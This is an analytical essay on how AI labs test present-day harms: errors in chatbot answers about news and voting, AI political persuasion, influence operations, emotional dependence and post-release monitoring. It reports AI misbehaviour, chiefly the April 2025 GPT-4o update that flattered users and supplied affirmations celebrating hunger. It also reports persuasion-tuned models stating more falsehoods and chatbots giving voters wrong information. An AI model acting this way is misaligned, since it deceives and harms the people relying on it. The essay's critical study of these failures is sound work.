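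These harms require different tests. To find errors, researchers have to ask the model questions that people ask in practice and check its answers against reliable sources. Refusal tests show whether a model will help a propagandist, but investigators have to follow the propagandist's posts across social media to learn whether anybody read them. To measure persuasion, researchers have to randomly assign some people to talk to the model, then compare their opinions with those of people who were not assigned to do so.

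### Errors in answers about news and voting

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

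The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about news, but those answers were not necessarily false. The most common fault, in 31% of answers, was poor sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that never made it. An answer with this fault can still leave a reader with a true belief. A better measure of false information is the share of answers with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts, which beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports as 20%.

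Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If the four assistants answered about the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The assistants seemed to be improving. ASIS International reports that, on BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in February 2025 to 37% in the later study.

Errors about voting can do more definite harm. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises an audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. Researchers put popular questions from Google's autocomplete, word for word, to seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate information. In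 5.9%, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three of its answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven services answered the same number of questions, the other four services must have averaged about 7%, so existing technology could have avoided many of the errors. Voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

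*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story published the day before the election, includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This objection is reasonable in principle, since the consumer app adds instructions and a banner that directs voters to a reliable source, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results from Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

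Other audits produced higher figures, partly because they defined failure differently. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. In an earlier test, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most of the testers judged about half the answers inaccurate, including an answer from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. These results do not show a trend, because an incomplete answer is a much less serious failure than a wrong one.

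An audit also can't show whether voters would be better off without chatbots. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He pointed out that few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert quoted in the story thought a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students with a search engine did as well. The reported audits count faulty answers, but no one has established how many voters missed a deadline because of them.

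### Why laboratory scores are so much higher

AI models can score very well on misinformation in laboratory tests. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models on ten safety policies using Aymara, a tool that writes hostile prompts and marks the answers automatically. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation, their highest score on any policy, and 12 of them scored 100%. The test was not lenient in general, since the same models averaged 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

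Much of the gap between the 95.7% figure and the audit results comes from differences in the questions. Contreras illustrates the method with prompts about whether vaccines cause autism, whether 5G spreads COVID-19 and whether the Earth is flat. Training data will contain many refutations of these claims. A registration deadline may appear on only a few official pages, may differ between states, and may have changed since the developer trained the model, so a model that rejects well-known false claims may still get a deadline wrong.

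The tests also define success differently. Under Aymara's policy, a model should not generate or affirm falsehoods and should decline if it is uncertain, so a refusal counts as safe even though it leaves a voter without an answer. Journalists in the EBU study marked an answer down for a misattributed quotation. An automated check of whether the model endorsed a conspiracy theory would probably pass that answer.

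Small samples make perfect scores easier to get. Contreras began with 25 prompts on misinformation and discarded three, including one about how to legally change election votes after suspected fraud, because the automatic marking was inconsistent. A model with a 5% chance of failing each prompt would still pass all 22 remaining prompts about 32% of the time (0.95^22).

The laboratory score is therefore useful evidence that models avoid repeating well-known myths, but it does not estimate how often chatbot users receive false information.

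### How far a conversation changes political views

The largest experiments on persuasion are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared a control group with the participants a model had tried to persuade.

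The average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. About two-fifths of the effect remained after a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training for persuasion increased chatbots' persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give a lot of facts and evidence. Using personal information to tailor arguments to the individual, a common fear about chatbots, added less than one point on average. A small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after extra training, so testing only the frontier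 labs' own products would miss some of the risk.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. When they told GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods produced 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

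One possible reason is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of well-established ones. A lab that measured only persuasion or only accuracy would miss this trade-off. The trade-off gives voters some protection if developers train for accuracy, but a campaign that cares only about winning has no reason to do so.

These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but the researchers paid people to have the conversations. In ordinary life, a campaign first has to find people who are willing to talk to its chatbot. As a rough guide:

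*average shift across the electorate* = *share of voters reached* × *average effect on them*

If one voter in 50 had a conversation that shifted their opinion by the average of 9.4 points, the electorate's average opinion would shift by about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale. People can also change their minds about a policy without changing their vote.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin and colleagues tested whether conversations with AI could change voters' views of candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, comparable conversations moved opposition voters by about ten points. American voters already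 had strong opinions of both candidates, which probably explains some of the difference.

### Campaigns with small audiences

Labs publish reports on the propagandists they catch. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes nine influence operations. Anthropic and OpenAI rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures reach from Category One, for content confined to a single community on a single platform, to Category Six. Category Four includes operations that get their material into mainstream media.

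| Operation | Material | Category |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency working for paying clients (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Russian network Rybar (OpenAI) | Posts and comments on X and Telegram | High Three |
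| Russian operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Daily content for a radio station | Four |
| Russian-linked commentary on Africa (OpenAI) | Articles under the name of an apparently invented academic | Low Four |

The operations with the most articles or accounts did not reach the most people. Anthropic found that most of the content attracted little or no real engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. The operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station, whereas the French agency published in about 20 languages, with support from more than 250 fake commenting accounts, but had almost no audience.

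OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that is close to a natural experiment. A Rybar operator generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, so followers account for most of the gap, though the more popular tweet also got more views per follower.

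In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake research institute whose website claimed famous scholars as its experts. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the site on social media, where a typical post got few views. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

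These reports have a bias that is hard to correct, because labs see only the operations they detect on their own products, and the most skilled operators may be the least likely to appear. Anthropic acknowledges that, without help from other sources, it cannot see what happens once an operation goes live. The Breakout Scale also measures how far a story spreads, not whether people believe it, so a false story could have a low rating and still matter in a village or a small constituency.

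Refusals don't necessarily stop a campaign either. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, which a refusal test would have counted as a pass. The user later asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

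### The argument that supply was never the problem

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that fears about generative AI and elections exceed what the evidence supports. Propagandists have always had plenty of false stories but too few people willing to read and believe them, and AI does not give people more time to read. Most people see little misinformation, and those who see a lot tend to seek it out because it agrees with what they already think. Elections are also hard to swing with any message, since voters have settled loyalties and hear from many other sources.

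In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the real cases they examined. Some journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. In the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or giving an old photograph a false caption. Their sample came from a list of known cases, mostly from 2024, so it is weaker evidence about material that spread in private messages or about the better tools available now.

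Evidence from elections since then has mostly supported the sceptics on deliberate propaganda. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor of a Russian state outlet used Claude to write articles, and spread invented claims about the country's president. Where Anthropic could match Claude's text to a published Telegram post, the post had about 2,000 views. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, equivalent to five in 250,000. That figure is reassuring about ordinary users but is weak evidence about organised campaigns, because a single account can run 70 fake news sites.

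But the sceptics' argument does not cover errors. A person who asks a chatbot when to vote already wants the information, and a wrong answer reaches someone who needed the right one. The argument also assumes that persuaders must compete for attention, which the companies that run popular chatbots already have. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations in Claude's consumer app touched on politics, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting.

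Most of those people wanted information and did not ask Claude to choose for them. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so they are less able to rely on settled loyalties to resist a slanted answer. According to McQue, NPR's journalists also got four of five chatbots to list candidates to vote for. A chatbot that consistently favoured one side in such races could affect results without a propagandist having to find an audience.

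### What labs test before an election

Anthropic's election tests are the clearest published example. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes 300 harmful requests, such as writing false election information, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the tactics of influence operations, Opus scored 94% and Sonnet 90%.

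Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign on their own. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards, much as it does in weapons evaluations, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, completed more than half of the tasks.

Anthropic's test for errors was much less direct. It asked Claude more than 600 questions about the midterms and recorded whether it searched the web, which Opus did 92% of the time and Sonnet 95%. Anthropic did not report whether the answers were correct. Even if every answer Opus gave without searching was wrong, those answers would produce an error rate of only 8%, far below the one in three that auditors found for Claude in October. The auditors may have tested other versions, or settings in which Claude searched less. Otherwise, Claude must often have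 given wrong answers after searching, which a count of searches cannot detect.

The near-perfect scores on the 600 requests don't conflict with the October audit either, since a helpful answer with the wrong deadline could pass.

Before each release, Anthropic tests whether its models treat opposing political views with equal care. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. This test can detect lopsided answers, but it doesn't measure whether users change their minds. Google DeepMind's randomised studies of manipulation can measure that, so they are the right kind of test for this harm. OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, relies partly on tools that mark the origin of AI-generated content. It accepts in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that these markers "aren't a complete solution".

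The charge of neglect is weakest for deliberately false information. Labs test whether their models will help produce it, look for influence operations that get past their safeguards, and publish evidence that often embarrasses them. If the sceptics are right about demand for false information, much more testing of this kind would bring little benefit. The charge is stronger for persuasion, because only some labs study its effects on people and few have said what result would delay a release.

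The criticism is strongest for ordinary errors, which are the easiest of the three harms to test. Checking whether a chatbot gives the right registration deadline doesn't require simulating an attacker or recruiting 77,000 people. A nonprofit collected more than 150,000 answers before the midterms, using questions that anyone can find in a search box. Labs do run general accuracy tests, but the small number of company papers on misinformation suggests that they give the wider subject little priority. They could run the nonprofit's check on their finished products every week before an election, in English and Spanish, and publish the share of answers that would have made someone lose their vote.

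## Emotional dependence on chatbots and measurement after release

Emotional dependence on a chatbot can develop over months of conversations in which every answer is acceptable by itself. This makes it harder to test for than a factual error, such as a wrong registration deadline, which a tester can identify from a single answer regardless of who asked.

A hypothetical 24-year-old moves to a new city and talks to a chatbot every evening. Its replies are warm, and when he is too tired to meet a colleague, it says he deserves a quiet night. None of the replies breaks a policy. If each evening's conversation reduced his chance of phoning a friend the next day by 1%, and the reductions compounded, he would be 63% less likely to phone after 100 evenings (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A test of any single evening would almost certainly miss the 1% effect.

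OpenAI explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request can look ordinary until someone reads it alongside earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, the company also listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

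OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on what followed.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

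The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. A small number of real users who tried it also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these vague concerns.

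The trial with real users was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to flatter people for approval would tend to do well.

Users soon complained about the flattery. OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

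OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and changed its standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when it could measure them only roughly. The developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

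OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update had harmed, but it admitted that it had not been paying enough attention to how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### How many users show signs of distress

Six months later, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that HODL FM reported at the time.

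| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. At the same rates, the first row would represent 630,000 people and each of the others 1.35 million. Adding the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign.

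The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and an automated detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, nearly half of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its figures may change materially.

Even a perfect count of people in distress would not measure the harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been suicidal or psychotic anyway, and some may have turned to a chatbot because they were. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT, the comparison that uplift trials make for weapons. If ChatGPT made 2% of the 1.2 million people in the second row worse and helped 5%, it would have harmed 24,000 people and helped 60,000. Swapping the percentages would reverse those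 numbers, but OpenAI's estimate could be 0.15% in both cases.

Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is somewhat different because it can only develop through use. OpenAI's category is meant to exclude healthy use and identify signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But a conversation rarely shows whether a person neglected friends because of the chatbot or started using it after losing them.

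The estimates could also miss people. A user who has become slightly lonelier may never say anything that a detector recognises.

The share of bad responses would be more informative. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 made responses that fall short of the company's standards 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness and about suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. But it gave no starting rates for ordinary use, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

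### Lawsuits over OpenAI and Character.AI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and advised him on how to proceed (Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*). OpenAI has denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help (Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*).

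By February 2026, a court had combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Combining the cases was a procedural step that did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged.

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, faced similar claims. Strauss and colleagues recount that plaintiffs alleged its chatbots were addictive by design and had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who formed romantic relationships with them. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, which does not establish that the allegations were true.

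Lawsuits can provide evidence that surveys and usage statistics lack, since a court can examine many months of one person's messages and hear testimony from people who knew them. But families sue over the worst outcomes, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how often a chatbot harms its users.

### The tests OpenAI added

OpenAI already tested how its models responded to suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its standard pre-release tests. It then ran the new tests on the version of GPT-5 that it had been offering since August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version complied with policy in 27% of the difficult mental health cases and 51% of the emotional reliance cases, compared with 65% to 93% in the 11 categories that OpenAI was already testing. The version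 released on 3 October scored 93% on mental health and 98% on emotional reliance.

These scores suggest that the model behaved worst where OpenAI had not been testing, and that the company could fix much of the problem within seven weeks once it tried. The categories may not be equally difficult, but OpenAI built all of them around cases that its existing models handled badly.

More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers or rating responses. The raters judged that the new version gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They agreed on 71% to 77% of ratings. Because clinicians often disagree about what good care is, a score of 98% measures compliance with OpenAI's policy far more precisely than it measures good care.

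The first tests used fixed conversations and judged only the model's last reply. In the simulated conversations that OpenAI has since added, and later used on Astra, problems can develop over a long exchange, and every message counts towards the score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, compares four models that ChatGPT has used for quick replies:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
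|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

Most of the improvement came with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on emotional reliance, though OpenAI found the difference could be due to chance. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three tests. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from the models they replaced.

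Scores per message look better than scores per conversation would. If 96.3% of messages comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has about a 53% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.963^20). As with jailbreaks, failures probably cluster, which would lower that figure. Even so, a small drop in the score could matter to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours.

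Even these tests measure only whether the model violated policy, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5*. Because the users are simulated, the tests cannot measure whether a chatbot leads people to stop seeing their friends.

OpenAI has also tried to detect danger that builds up across separate conversations. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time when a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's difficult multi-conversation tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The summaries address acute danger but not emotional dependence, which is the harm most likely to develop over many conversations.

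Anthropic has not published a comparable score for dependence. Its tests concentrate on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests that involved clear risk. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later did worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic dealt with this largely by changing the instructions in its own chat app. Other products built on these models don't automatically include those instructions.

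### Evidence or litigation

One reading of this history is that OpenAI responds to evidence. It withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, before any lawsuit over it could have had an effect, and published an unflattering explanation. It was working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, earlier in the month the Raine family sued. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company was already improving how its models responded to distress when it announced a 120-day plan in September.

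The less favourable reading is that OpenAI acts only after people are hurt and families sue. It had researchers studying emotional reliance before April 2025 but did not make their work part of a release test until October, after a public failure and a wrongful-death suit. The danger was already known, since plaintiffs had sued Character.AI before the GPT-4o update. The 120-day plan came within days of the Raine suit.

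Scientific evidence, bad publicity and legal pressure came at the same time, so the dates can't be used to determine which reading is right. They do show that knowing about a risk was not enough to get it included in the release process.

OpenAI's later decisions are a better guide to whether the tests matter now. In May 2025 it committed to blocking releases over a model's behaviour even on rough evidence. That November it released GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored worse on emotional reliance in OpenAI's tests than the version it replaced (94.5% compared with 98.6%). OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that early measurements in live use also pointed to a decline, though with low statistical confidence. The new model still did better than the August version, so releasing it may have been reasonable. But OpenAI has not published an emotional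 reliance score below which it would block a release.

### Measuring effects after release

The GPT-4o case supports monitoring models after release, because OpenAI learned more from two days of public use than from its tests. Several monitoring methods exist, but none detects every problem.

Labs can study usage without staff reading people's conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio uses an AI model to summarise conversations, remove identifying details and group similar conversations, so analysts see patterns rather than individual chats. In 2025 Strauss and colleagues objected that Clio covered Anthropic's app but not businesses using Anthropic's models, a gap the company has since narrowed in its Economic Index. Usage studies can reveal a sudden change in what people discuss, but they contain little about what happens after someone closes the app.

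Rare harms are also hard to measure in a small trial with live users. Suppose one user in 10,000 gets a dangerous response each week, and a new model raises that rate by 30%. In a week-long trial with 100,000 users on each model, a lab would expect 10 cases with the old model and 13 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lab would need about two million users on each model to have a good chance of detecting the increase. For this reason, OpenAI continues these measurements after a full release, when many more people use the model.

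Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. Researchers collect them in public databases, often from news stories. But journalists write about deaths and dramatic delusions, not about people who have gradually stopped going out. The databases also don't record how many people used the same product without trouble.

Controlled trials are the best way to find out how a chatbot affects its users. In March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial with 981 participants. They randomly assigned people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so people who were already lonelier may have chosen to use it more. A trial that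 asked some willing participants to halve their use would test more directly whether heavier use causes these problems. Researchers could not ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot they expected to be harmful, so trials will provide the least evidence about the users at greatest risk.

### Opening the logs to outsiders

Independent researchers can run trials of their own, but only the companies have the full record of what their chatbots told people. Strauss and colleagues, who found no papers on addiction or relationships with AI in their collection, want companies to share some of it. Strauss and colleagues propose a system modelled on the disclosure of financial trades. For high-risk applications, companies would provide three streams of data:

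- logs of events, with random noise added to hide any one person's contribution
- technical records of how the system handled each request
- details of the model, such as its version, training methods and known limitations

Access would depend on who was asking. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Researchers could use the model details to check whether a change in users' conversations followed a particular update, as happened with GPT-4o.

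Companies have a reason to resist sharing logs with researchers, because plaintiffs could also use them in lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues therefore want legal protection for companies that share data and for researchers who examine it. They cite American banking rules that require banks to report suspicious transactions but protect them from civil liability for reports filed in good faith. If the protection for AI companies covered lawsuits over what the logs reveal, and not only lawsuits over sharing them, it could leave injured users with no remedy.

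Privacy is a more serious objection. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing a name from a long conversation about a marriage or an illness may not hide whose it is. These records are sensitive enough that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats in Character.AI's bankruptcy, TechSpot reported in November 2026. Adding noise to the data protects people but makes rare events harder to study. Dependence is especially difficult to study because a researcher has to follow one person over months, and a longer record makes that person easier to identify. Asking volunteers to donate their chat histories would avoid some of these problems, though the volunteers might not be typical users.

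Strauss and colleagues expect the cost to be small because software for recording this information in standard formats already exists. That is plausible for the recording, but somebody would also have to vet researchers, run secure computers and check what data leaves them, which would burden a small company more than OpenAI.

Access to logs would also not settle what caused a harm. A researcher might find that people who talk to a chatbot at 3 a.m. are more likely to mention suicide, but insomnia and depression could explain both. The logs would be most useful when combined with surveys or health records, with users' consent, or when a company releases an update to some users before others. A staggered release would let researchers compare the two groups almost as they would in a trial.

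### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing many casualties or very large losses. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not ordinarily qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also focuses on catastrophic risks.

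Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including any that lead directly or indirectly to a person's death or to serious harm to someone's health, which the Code of Practice takes to include mental health. A company could therefore have to report a single user's suicide if it had good reason to suspect that its model contributed. But the company may never learn that the user has died, which makes the link hard to suspect, let alone prove.

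Milder harms fall outside all three sets of rules. Companies would not have to report that users had become lonelier or more dependent unless this seriously damaged someone's health. They also would not have to report that an update had caused a chatbot to flatter hundreds of millions of people for four days.

Another California law, SB 243, deals specifically with companion chatbots. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rising number could mean that more users were in distress or that the operator had become better at noticing distress.

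## Weighing rare catastrophes against common harms

California's legislators addressed both kinds of harm in 2025, passing SB 53 on catastrophic risks and SB 243 on companion chatbots. A lab with two weeks left before a release has to choose between them, because testers can't work on pathogens and emotional reliance at the same time. Critics say that labs give catastrophic risks too large a share of their testing effort and that present-day harms get less attention as a result.

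### An invented example

Suppose AI creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity:

*expected deaths per year* = 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000

Suppose also that chatbots cause 400 additional deaths a year. All these numbers are invented. On these figures the attack is the larger expected harm, even though it probably won't happen in any given century. If the attack is ten times less likely, its expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year, and the chatbots' expected harm is four times as large.

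A lab still can't decide where to spend its next month of testing from the size of a harm alone, because testing may be much less effective against a large harm than a small one. Suppose an extra month on weapons would cut the chance of the attack by 2%, while the same month on chatbots would prevent 10% of the 400 deaths, or 40 a year.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths prevented by an extra month on weapons |
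|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2 |

If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, the attack is the larger harm, but spending the month on chatbots saves twice as many lives as spending it on the attack. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, both uses of the month save the same number of lives.

The 2% and the 10% are as hard to estimate as the probability. A test prevents harm only if it detects the problem, the lab acts on the result, and the lab's action stops the harm. The lab's action may not stop weapons harm if other companies' models offer similar help. One platform that Anthropic investigated this year sent a competitor's model the biology requests that Claude would refuse, so some of Claude's refusals probably moved the work rather than stopping it. The lab's action also fails to stop job loss, because employers can buy another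 model.

Labs also learn less from each additional test of the same risk. OpenAI found and fixed a large weakness the first time it tested for emotional reliance. A lab is unlikely to learn as much from another set of biology questions when its models already do well on most existing ones. This supports the critics' claim about proportion without settling which harm is larger overall.

It also matters who else could do the work. Only a lab can test a model that it hasn't released, and few outsiders have the expertise or legal permission to test for weapons. By contrast, a nonprofit can check a chatbot's answers about voting, and a labour ministry can count jobs. But this argument doesn't always favour work on catastrophes, since only OpenAI could have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update before release.

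### Harms that nobody can undo

The formula treats 10 million deaths in one year as equal to 1,000 deaths a year for 10,000 years. Most people would consider the first much worse, because hospitals, food supplies and governments might fail together and cause further deaths.

A lab can also learn from a common harm while it is still happening, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, withdrawing the model won't stop the epidemic, which is the main argument for testing before release. Monitoring a model after release may be cheaper and more accurate for harms the company can correct, but it has to find the irreversible ones beforehand.

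A suicide, like a catastrophe, is irreversible for the person who dies and for the family, but a company can prevent later deaths by repairing the chatbot. It can't do that once it has made the model available for anyone to download, whichever kind of harm the model causes.

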